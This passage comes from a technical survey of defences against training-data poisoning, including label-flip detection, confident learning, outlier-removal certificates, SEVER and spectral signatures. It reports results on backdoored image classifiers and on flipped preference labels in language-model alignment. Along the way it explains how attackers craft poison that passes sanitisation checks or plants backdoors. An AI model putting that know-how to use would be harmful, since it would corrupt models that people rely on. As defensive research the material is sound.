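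Small groups of correctly labelled examples are at particular risk of being relabelled. Suppose a dataset contains three correctly labelled emails in a minority language, and all the emails around them have the other label. Each of the three has at most two neighbours with the same label, so with k = 5 and η = 0.6 the rule relabels them all. With k = 10, it would relabel a group of five. A larger k protects better against heavy poisoning but also relabels larger groups of correctly labelled exceptions.

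### One outlier detector per class

In a companion study, *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues relied on a trusted set. The defender fits one outlier detector to the set's spam and another to its good mail. A new email labelled "spam" goes only to the spam detector. If the label is false, the email may lie far from any trusted spam.

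Several detectors performed similarly on Spambase. One of the simplest detectors measures the distance from a new email to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted emails in its class. It rejects the new email if this distance is larger than it is for 99% of the trusted emails. The researchers used 200 emails to train the classifier and another 200 as the trusted set.

Without an attack, the classifier's error on Spambase was 0.112. An attacker who could design whole examples to do maximum damage raised it to 0.195 with 20% poison, and the detectors reduced it to 0.116. Random label flips at the same rate raised the error to 0.180, and the detectors reduced it only to 0.149. The detectors undid about 95% of the damage from the designed examples but less than half of the damage from random flips.

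The designed examples had extreme values because nothing in the attack required them to look normal. The flipped examples were real emails, and many good emails are similar to some spam email. Random flipping does less harm than the designed attack when nobody checks the data, but it did more harm with these detectors in place. A statistical correction made for noisy labels did not solve the problem either, and against random flips on Spambase it left the classifier with more errors than no defence.

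### Confident learning

All these checks depend on a good measure of distance, which is hard to define for photographs or long texts. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*, uses a classifier's predictions instead. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this for each part, so that every prediction comes from a model that was not trained on the example in question.
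2. For each class j, take all examples labelled j and average the probability that the classifier gives to j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. Count an example as truly belonging to class j if its predicted probability for j is at least tⱼ. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Enter the counts in a matrix C, where C[i][j] is the number of examples that have the label i but seem to belong to class j. The entries off the diagonal are the suspected errors.

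In an example adapted from the paper, the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If a picture labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.85 for dog, the method counts it as a mislabelled dog. If it gets 0.70 for dog and 0.25 for fox, neither class reaches its threshold, so the method doesn't count the picture. Separate thresholds help because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others.

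The matrix also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose 100 pictures have the label "fox", and the method counts 45 of them as foxes and 15 as dogs and leaves out the other 40. Scaling the counts to 100 gives 75 foxes and 25 dogs, so an estimated 25 labels are wrong. The defender can then remove either the 15 pictures counted as dogs or the 25 with the lowest predicted probability of being a fox.

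Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and about two-thirds of the labels it flagged were wrong. Training without the flagged examples raised accuracy from about 78% to 91%.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to look for honest mistakes in ten public datasets. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On this basis, they estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The share of flagged labels that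 were really wrong averaged 51% but varied widely:

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 93 | 82 | 88% |

Precision was lowest for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where confirmed errors were rarest. On ImageNet, the method missed more bad labels than it found. Experts who examined a sample of the pictures found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones, and the method had flagged only about a tenth of the pictures. Most of the missed cases were pictures that showed two classes at once, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged to a different class.

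Many false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. In a set of Amazon reviews, the method flagged sarcastic one-star reviews, including "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because the classifier treated their literal wording as positive. Deleting such examples automatically would remove rare cases that the model has few other chances to learn from. Northcutt and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which labels people should check first.

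### When an attacker chooses the flips

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars, but the method assumes that every picture of a leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. This is a reasonable approximation for honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose which pictures to mislabel. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes simulated hostile labellers who always gave the second most plausible answer. For a blurred 4, they chose the other digit it most resembled. Their errors depended on both the picture and the labeller, so recording who supplied each label gives a defender more evidence.

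Cross-validation doesn't help much against coordinated flips either. In the earlier example of 1,000 genuine bank messages marked as spam, each of the four classifiers trains on about 750 of them. If the training set contains few correctly labelled messages from the bank, the classifier confidently predicts "spam" for the remaining 250, so the false labels look correct.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied label flips designed to plant a backdoor. The attack, called FLIP, changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the pictures. When the researchers added a faint wave pattern to pictures of trucks, the trained model classified 99.7% of them as deer.

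The researchers ran the same nearest-neighbour check using image features from different models. In one of the attacks, the pattern made the poisoned model classify dogs as cats. They scored the check by the probability that it ranks a random flipped example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels. In a control, it scored 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned model but trained on clean labels. The poisoned model's features worked poorly because training had moved the flipped pictures close to others with the same false label. A defender should therefore compare examples using a model that was not trained on the suspect labels.

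Dey and Islam also used the DINOv2 features to compare each picture with the average of each class. For trucks and deer, deleting the 2,981 most suspicious pictures reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised ordinary accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%. With the same features and number of deletions, confident learning left the success rate at 51%. For dogs and cats, the attack still worked about a quarter of the time after deletions based on class averages, and 67% of the time after confident learning. Confident learning had a slightly better overall ranking score on this pair, but it put fewer flipped examples at the top of the list, where the deletions happen. It makes sense to judge a check by retraining the model, as Dey and Islam did, rather than by a detection score.

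The results for the two pairs of classes seem to differ because dogs and cats overlap more than trucks and deer do. No truck in the training set had mostly deer among its nearest neighbours, but for 265 dogs at least half of the neighbours were cats. An attacker who knows the rule can relabel those dogs as cats without raising suspicion. If nobody relabels them, the neighbour check is more likely to flag them than other correctly labelled dogs. To catch 90% of the flips, the class-average check had to delete 69 correctly labelled pictures for trucks and deer, but 2,082 for dogs and cats.

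### Flipped preferences in language-model training

In the preference pairs used to train language models, a flip reverses which answer is marked as better, though both answers are genuine. Neighbours are less useful here because each label compares two particular answers, and the dataset may contain no similar comparison to check it against.

*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier research in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels manipulated the model and got past conventional defences. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, that would be 480 flips. According to theory cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an attacker who injects new pairs instead of flipping labels must inject a number proportional to the dataset's size. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips that can steer a reward model, which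 scores answers during training, towards an attacker's target. Such results could help a defender work out how many flips a check can safely miss.

*SAFER* breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and uses those features to find bad pairs for cleaning. Other methods filter pairs by applying rules of thumb or combining several models.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) try to limit the damage from flipped labels without identifying them. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their analysis covers a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one, z the model's current preference for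 the better answer, σ the logistic function and β a training constant. A correct pair contributes the gradient β(σ(z) − 1)v, and a flipped pair contributes βσ(z)v. Flipping a label therefore changes the pair's gradient by βv at every stage of training.

The length of βv therefore measures how much a flip of that pair could change training. Flipping the label only reverses the sign of v, so the attacker cannot alter this score that way. The defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels were flipped. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

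Yang and colleagues ran their main test on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They flipped 30% of the pairs, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured how far the resulting model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attack concentrated on high-scoring pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This attack was close to ideal for the defence, because the flips were where the defence was designed to find them. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target model, lowering the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when both the defended and the undefended model also had a penalty for moving far from their starting point.

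Removing 48,000 pairs sacrifices a lot of data, and the deleted pairs are those with the most dissimilar answers, which may include some of the clearest examples of good and bad behaviour. With fewer flips, the loss of clean data and the bias from the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The defender also has to guess K in advance. If K is lower than the number of flips, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more good data than necessary. When a developer can identify the bad pairs, swapping the two answers may work better than deleting the pairs, as it did with OLMo 2.

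## Outlier removal against an attacker who knows the rule

Paudice and colleagues simulated an attacker who did not try to make the designed examples look normal. A real attacker may know or guess that the developer removes outliers, and choose examples that the rule will keep. Security engineers generally plan for this, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system works.

Two linked Stanford studies measured how much harm such an attacker can do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated a limit on the damage under two simple removal rules. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common checks against poison designed to pass all of them. In both, the attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and adds examples to raise a linear classifier's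 overall error rate.

### The sphere and the slab

Let x be an example with label y, μ(y) the mean of the examples with that label, and μ(−y) the mean of the other class. The two rules keep the example if:

Sphere: ‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r

Slab: |(x − μ(y)) · (μ(y) − μ(−y))| ≤ s

The sphere rule measures the Euclidean distance from x to its class mean. The slab rule measures that distance only along the line between the two class means, so it ignores differences that don't help tell the classes apart.

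Suppose that a spam filter measures two things about each email, the number of sales phrases and the length in hundreds of words. Good mail averages (2, 5) and spam averages (10, 5). The means differ by 8 sales phrases and have the same length, so the slab score is 8 times the difference in sales phrases. With r = 5 and s = 24, the rules treat four emails labelled "spam" as follows:

| Email | Distance from spam mean | Slab score | Result |
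|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 6) | 1.4 | 8 | both rules keep it |
| (10, 14) | 9.0 | 0 | sphere removes it |
| (6, 5) | 4.0 | 32 | slab removes it |
| (8, 9) | 4.5 | 16 | both rules keep it |

Only the sphere rule flags the second email, which is unusually long, and only the slab rule flags the third, which is halfway between spam and good mail. If a defender applies both rules, the attacker can only use emails that pass both.

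### A limit on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues asked how much harm the worst possible poison inside that region could do. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers that minimize the hinge loss. This loss is max(0, 1 − y θ · x), where θ holds the model's parameters, x holds the example's features, and y is its label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero for an example classified correctly by a wide enough margin and at least 1 for a misclassified example, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate.

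For any fixed model, the most harmful poison consists of copies of a single point, the permitted one with the highest loss. If the attacker adds ε poisoned examples for each clean one, the total loss per clean example is at most:

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × highest loss of any permitted point

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so whatever poison the attacker chose, the trained model's total loss is at most U(θ) for any model θ. Its loss on the clean data is also at most U(θ), because the poisoned examples can't have negative losses.

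For example, suppose that some model has an average clean loss of 0.04, and that no permitted point has a loss above 0.2 under this model. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, U is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10, so no permitted poison can push the error on the clean training data above 10%. Every model gives a valid limit, and the researchers searched for the lowest one:

1. Start with any model.
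2. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under that model.
3. Calculate U, and keep the lowest value so far.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that point.
5. Go back to step 2, until there is one point for each poisoned example the attacker may add.

The points from step 2 also form a candidate attack. Training on them shows how much damage this attack does. If that damage is close to U, the limit is not too pessimistic.

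The certificate assumes that the model makes about as many errors on new data as on the clean training data, which requires a large enough dataset and a model that doesn't overfit. It also assumes that removing outliers doesn't discard clean examples that matter. That is doubtful for a strict rule, and Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of thresholds that remove 30% of the data. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks. Because the calculation starts from clean data, it can help a developer choose a rule in advance but can't certify a model trained on data of unknown quality. The certificate also limits only the overall error, not the damage from a targeted attack.

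### Digits and film reviews

In the first experiments, the defender knew the true class means, which the attacker could not influence:

| Dataset | Examples | Measurements per example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | at most 4% error with 30% poison; certified limit 7% |
| Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | at most 4% error with 30% poison; certified limit 10% |
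| IMDB, film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | error rose from 12% to 23% with 3% poison |

The two image datasets were safe even with a lot of poison, but a tenth as much nearly doubled the error on film reviews. The 1s and 7s are far apart compared with the variation within each class, so a point that passes as a 1 can't move the boundary much. Positive and negative reviews have similar means, and each of the 89,527 measurements records whether a review contains a particular word. Most of these words don't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film, but they all enlarge the region in which the attacker can place poison. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) later derived a similar theoretical result. Its limit on the damage is lower when the classes are compact and well separated and the permitted region is small, all measured along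 the direction that the classifier uses.

For IMDB, the certified limit on damage was also far above what the researchers achieved, partly because the calculation allowed fractions of words. The attack proved that IMDB was vulnerable, which the high limit alone would not have done.

### When poison moves the means

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may already contain poison. Suppose the spam filter's training set has 100 genuine spam emails, and an attacker adds one email at (6, 5) labelled "spam". The mean number of sales phrases in the spam class falls from 10 to 9.96. The added email's slab score is 31.5, which is above the cutoff of 24, so the rule removes it. If the attacker instead adds 30 such emails, the mean falls to 9.08 and each one's slab score drops to 21.8, so the rule keeps all 30.

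When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the means from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify both datasets as resilient. A trusted set can therefore be valuable when there is a lot of poison, since the error on the digits was 4% with the true means instead of 40%. It would not have protected the IMDB classifier, which failed even with the true means.

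*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analysed sphere and slab rules, built from a clean initial dataset, for models that learn from a continuous stream of examples. Under a slab rule, the attacker could not produce some models with any amount of permitted poison, but could get as close as desired to others. A trusted set therefore protects the reference a rule uses, but the rule may still permit harmful examples.

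### Five checks against 3% poison

Few attackers control 30% of a dataset, so Koh and colleagues allowed at most 3%. They tested five checks, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class:

- the sphere rule;
- the slab rule;
- a loss check, which removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly;
- a check based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main patterns of variation in the data and removes examples that don't follow them;
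- a nearest-neighbour check, which removes examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours.

The defender computed all the means, models and patterns from the poisoned data. Existing attacks, which were not designed to pass these checks, failed. Attacks designed to pass them raised the error on Enron spam from 3% to about 24%, and on IMDB from 12% to about 29%, whichever check the defender used. The error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 8%, and the error on the 1s and 7s hardly changed, which agrees with the earlier certificate.

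For Enron, 3% poison means adding about 124 emails to 4,137. Each check removed about 213 emails, so a check that ranked the poison highest could have removed all of it. Instead, the attack caused about 215 extra mistakes on a test set of 1,035 emails.

The checks failed because poisoned examples can make one another look normal. If an attacker adds many similar examples, each has close neighbours, even if the group is far from the honest data. The model may also fit the group well, because fitting one member means fitting them all, and the SVD check may treat the group as one of the main patterns. Removing exact duplicates does not reliably solve this, because near-copies have the same effect.

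On Enron, stronger regularization, which limits how much a model can respond to any one example, generally increased the damage when the defender used the sphere rule. The poison could still influence the model, and the restricted model had more trouble fitting the genuine mail.

The attacker in these tests had advantages that a real one might lack, including access to the test set. When the researchers changed the defender's training algorithm or loss function without adapting the attack, the loss check prevented much of the damage, but the other checks did no better than before. Some of the poisoned emails might have looked strange to a person, because the attack chose word counts and did not have to produce grammatical sentences.

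Koh and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated outlier detectors would solve the problem, and point instead to a weakness in the training method. If a defender could directly minimize the number of mistakes, an attacker who controlled a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. Minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard in general, so practical classifiers minimize a substitute such as the hinge loss. That loss has no upper limit, so a few badly placed examples get much more weight.

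### Why averages mislead in many dimensions

Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, studies estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. An attacker can move a mean as far as they like with a single extreme value, but can hardly move a median that way. When each example has only one measurement, using the median solves most of the problem of estimating a typical value from poisoned data.

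When each example has thousands of measurements, taking the median of each measurement is no longer enough. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that poison can move the mean far even when no single example looks wrong. Suppose each example has d = 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. An honest example is typically √d = 100 away from the mean, because small differences in many measurements add up. A poisoned example that lies 100 away in a single direction is no farther from the mean than a typical honest one. If 1% of the examples are poisoned this way, all in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, or one standard deviation.

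In general, this error is proportional to ε√d. Taking the median of each measurement separately can give an error of the same order, because the poison can shift each one slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the reason modern methods look at how measurements vary together.

As a group, the poisoned examples increase the variance in the direction of the attack, from 1 to about 100 in the example. To move the mean by δ, a share ε of the data must lie about δ/ε from the mean, which adds roughly ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. A defender can therefore find the direction with the largest variance, remove the examples that lie farthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has too much variance. If the defender allows the poison to add at most 1 to the variance, 1% poison can move the mean by only about √0.01, or 0.1 standard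 deviations, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Researchers found the first efficient methods of this kind in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reduced the data and computing these methods need in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). The defender still has to know how much variance is normal. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a version for up to about 8% poison that uses separate clean samples to set the threshold for normal variance, so even a robust estimate may need a trusted set.

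### SEVER

SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sever*, applies the same idea to training a model. It looks for unusual variance in the gradients, which show how each example would change the model's parameters. The practical version works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate each example's gradient, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
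4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove a fixed share of the examples with the highest scores, and train again.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 100 training examples, 5 of them poisoned. Each poisoned example has a gradient of 9.5 for the second parameter and 0 for the first. At the end of training, the gradients sum to zero, so the 95 honest examples must average −0.5 for the second parameter. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter, the gradients of all 100 examples vary most for the second. The poisoned examples score 90.25 each, and the honest ones score 1.25 on average.

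SEVER has a mathematical guarantee that the resulting error depends on √ε and not on the number of parameters. The guarantee requires that honest gradients don't vary too much in any direction. The SEVER paper acknowledges that real data often vary strongly in a few directions, which would weaken the guarantee.

SEVER was tested on Enron with the attack method from the Stanford study. Without poison, the error was 3%. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised it to 7.3% with SEVER and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with other defenses, such as removing examples with high loss. With 3% poison and two rounds of removal, SEVER kept the error to 7% or less in 42 of 48 attacks, but the worst of the other six raised it to 13.5%. In those six, the first models classified some poisoned examples correctly, so the gradients of those examples were zero and SEVER could not detect them until it had removed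 others. With a third round of removal, the error was at most 7.4%.

These results are much better than those of the simpler checks, but they slightly overstate how well SEVER would work in practice. The researchers added the third round after seeing that two had failed, which a defender could not see without knowing which examples were poisoned. The number of removals also depended on the true share of poison. At 3% poison, SEVER discarded about 10% of each class, to allow for the possibility that all the poison had the rarer label. The researchers selected, from a large set, the attacks that did best against SEVER, but did not design any specifically to avoid its variance check.

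Gradients can also help against targeted attacks. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022) found that in one attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned pictures were responsible for its success. During training, the gradients of these pictures became unlike those of any others, so the researchers removed examples with isolated gradients. Removing the examples with the highest loss instead mostly discarded clean pictures. Their method depends on harmful examples being isolated, while SEVER is designed to detect harmful examples that act together.

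### What no rule can repair

More data can't eliminate the effect of poison. Diakonikolas and Kane show that even with normally distributed data and unlimited examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times ε. The attacker can take two slightly different distributions and add different poison to each so that the mixtures are identical. The defender then can't tell which distribution was the honest one.

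If the defender knows only that the variance is limited, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε when the poisoned fraction ε is small. Stronger assumptions about the clean data allow better guarantees. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) gives error bounds proportional to mε^(1 − 1/m) for a broad family that includes the normal and exponential distributions. The exponent approaches 1 as m increases, but the method uses a kind of optimization that requires a lot of computing.

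Once half the data may be corrupt, no rule can guarantee a single good answer. If 100 emails average 2 sales phrases, another 100 average 12, and the two groups are otherwise alike, nothing in the data shows which group is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that the defender can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. The defender can then use a small set of trusted examples to identify the right one, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

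Choosing from a list needs less trusted data than estimating the means directly. With 784 measurements and 200 trusted examples, a directly estimated mean would typically be off by √(784/200), or about two standard deviations. However, choosing from a list can't make the answers on it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough answers, which left large errors even after a correct choice, and studies how to produce better ones.

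### Tests and certificates from 2025 and 2026

SEVER did worse in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested SEVER and two other defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. The simulated attacker didn't know which defence was in use, and weighed the damage it could do against the risk of detection. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence. But those attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, and discarding honest examples can itself reduce accuracy.

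The defences also failed against large amounts of poison. TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the examples that the model fits best, began to miss poison in an artificial dataset when the poisoned share reached about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned examples. By then, the poison had probably shifted the model so far that it fitted clean examples no better than poisoned ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the share of poison. It predicts a range for each example's value and removes examples outside the range. If poison and honest data conflict, the model's uncertainty increases and the range widens, so the defence discards fewer honest examples. BayesClean did better than most alternatives when the share of poison exceeded 20% to 30%. A defence that used a trusted set also did well,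 except on house prices.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a trusted set that contains confirmed poison as well as confirmed clean examples. Someone inspects a sample of the data after an attack, and the method then looks for other examples that resemble the confirmed poison. The attacker can't know which examples the inspector will pick, but could make the poison varied enough that the confirmed examples don't represent the rest. The paper leaves tests against such an attacker to future work.

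Newer certificates avoid the approximations used in 2017 by following the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates how far a given amount of poison could move the model at each step. It overestimates this movement, so its limits are valid but may be much too high. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the poison, the whole of training and the final test as a single optimization problem. Solving it gives the exact worst case without any removal rule, but so far only for small linear models. The result also holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the training examples, so a developer who changes either needs a new certificate.

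## Backdoored images and fine-tuning text: outliers in learned features

The outlier rules in the Stanford experiments used raw measurements, such as the words in an email. Raw measurements work poorly for detecting a backdoored photograph, which may differ from an ordinary one by a single pixel. But a trained neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called learned features, which it uses to choose a class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned photographs often stand out in these features even when they don't stand out in the pixels.

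### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes. In one attack, they changed a single pixel to grey in photographs of aeroplanes, labelled these as birds and added them to the training set. Each attack used 250 or 500 poisoned photographs, equal to 5% or 10% of a class but only 0.5% or 1% of the dataset. The resulting networks classified about 92% to 93% of ordinary test photographs correctly, as a network trained on clean data did, so routine accuracy figures would not have revealed the attacks.

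The training set also contains thousands of correctly labelled aeroplanes, so only the grey pixel can explain why a few other aeroplanes are labelled "bird". Training therefore makes the network respond strongly to that pixel, and the response shows up in the features of the marked photographs but not in those of real birds. The method failed when the researchers applied it directly to the raw pixels, where the ordinary differences between birds are much larger than the mark.

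The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the features R(x) of every photograph x from one of the network's last layers.
3. Subtract the average features of the class, R̄.
4. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
5. Score each photograph by its squared component in that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
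6. Remove the photographs with the highest scores from every class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned photographs that the defender expects.
7. Train a new network on what remains.

This resembles SEVER, but it looks for unusual variation in features instead of gradients. These are some of the results:

| Target class | Poison added | Backdoor success before | Poison left | Backdoor success after | Same test, clean training data |
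|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last column gives the share of marked photographs that a network trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class. Compared with that baseline, the method removed almost all of the backdoor's effect. The most poison remained where the backdoor was weakest, which makes sense because the method detects the same response that makes a backdoor work. The 57 poisoned images left in the first row were too few to restore the backdoor.

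The defender doesn't know which class contains poison, so the method removes photographs from all ten. With 250 poisoned photographs, it removes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the dataset. With 500 poisoned photographs, it would be 14%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, but it might fall more on a dataset with many rare cases.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Suppose that poison makes up a share ε of a class, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. The method can then separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and more than 24σ apart at 1%. The method may also work at shorter distances, but rare poison is harder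 to find and can still be enough for an attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that 1% poison gave a 100% success rate against models that process program code.

A class with a lot of natural variety might also hide poisoned photographs. To test this, the researchers merged the cat and dog classes into one class, "pets". The method still left at most 6 poisoned photographs in any run.

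### Activation clustering

In the same month, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the examples in each class into two groups. The method takes the features from a network's last hidden layer, compresses them to about ten numbers per example, and groups the examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may both get the label "speed limit", but the network uses different evidence for each, so the two kinds of picture should form separate groups.

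When 10% of the handwritten digits were poisoned, the method put 99.97% of the examples in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews.

The algorithm splits a clean class in two as well, so the defender has to decide whether either group is poison. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split anywhere from 50/50 to 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the groups are, but the scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one group and use it to classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

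A person can also check the groups quickly. Among film reviews labelled "negative", the larger group's typical words included "bad" and "dull", while the smaller group's included "good", "fun" and the signature that served as the trigger. With that summary, a reviewer doesn't have to read all 479 reviews in the smaller group. Once the defender knows the true class, relabelling the poison and continuing to train can be faster than starting again. For the digits, this took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 through the full dataset for retraining from scratch.

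Chen and colleagues' method has the advantage of needing no trusted set. But poison made up roughly a tenth to a third of the target class in their tests, and a two-way split is less likely to isolate a group of only 1%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that learned features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in such cases, although 250 poisoned photographs were not enough for their two hand-made single-pixel backdoors to reach full strength.

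### SPECTRE and natural variation

Spectral signatures can fail if clean examples vary more in some other direction than the class varies in the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose a class has 95 clean photographs and 5 poisoned ones, and the network records two features. The first reflects the background. Clean photographs vary in it with a standard deviation of 3, and poisoned ones are average. The second reflects the trigger. Clean photographs average 0 on it with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned ones all score 8.

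| How the defender scales the features | Variance, background | Variance, trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 8.55 | 3.99 | removes unusual backgrounds |
| By the spread of all 100 photographs | 1 | 1 | neither feature stands out |
| By the spread of the clean photographs | 0.95 | 3.99 | removes the poison |

Without scaling, the poisoned photographs get the lowest possible score, so the method keeps all of them and discards clean ones. Scaling by the spread of all the data doesn't help, because the poison inflates the spread of the trigger feature.

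SPECTRE, a later method, is designed for the case in the last row. It uses robust statistics to estimate how the clean features vary, rescales the features accordingly and then looks for outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows mathematically that this type of check can fail without the rescaling, or with an ordinary estimate instead of a robust one.

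*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on datasets that a backdoored process had compressed into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated the poison in some of these datasets but not in CIFAR-10, and the paper concludes that it is not a reliable defence against that attack.

No scaling can help if the features of poisoned and clean examples overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had plausible labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images in it. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones.

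### Why a detector needs an assumption

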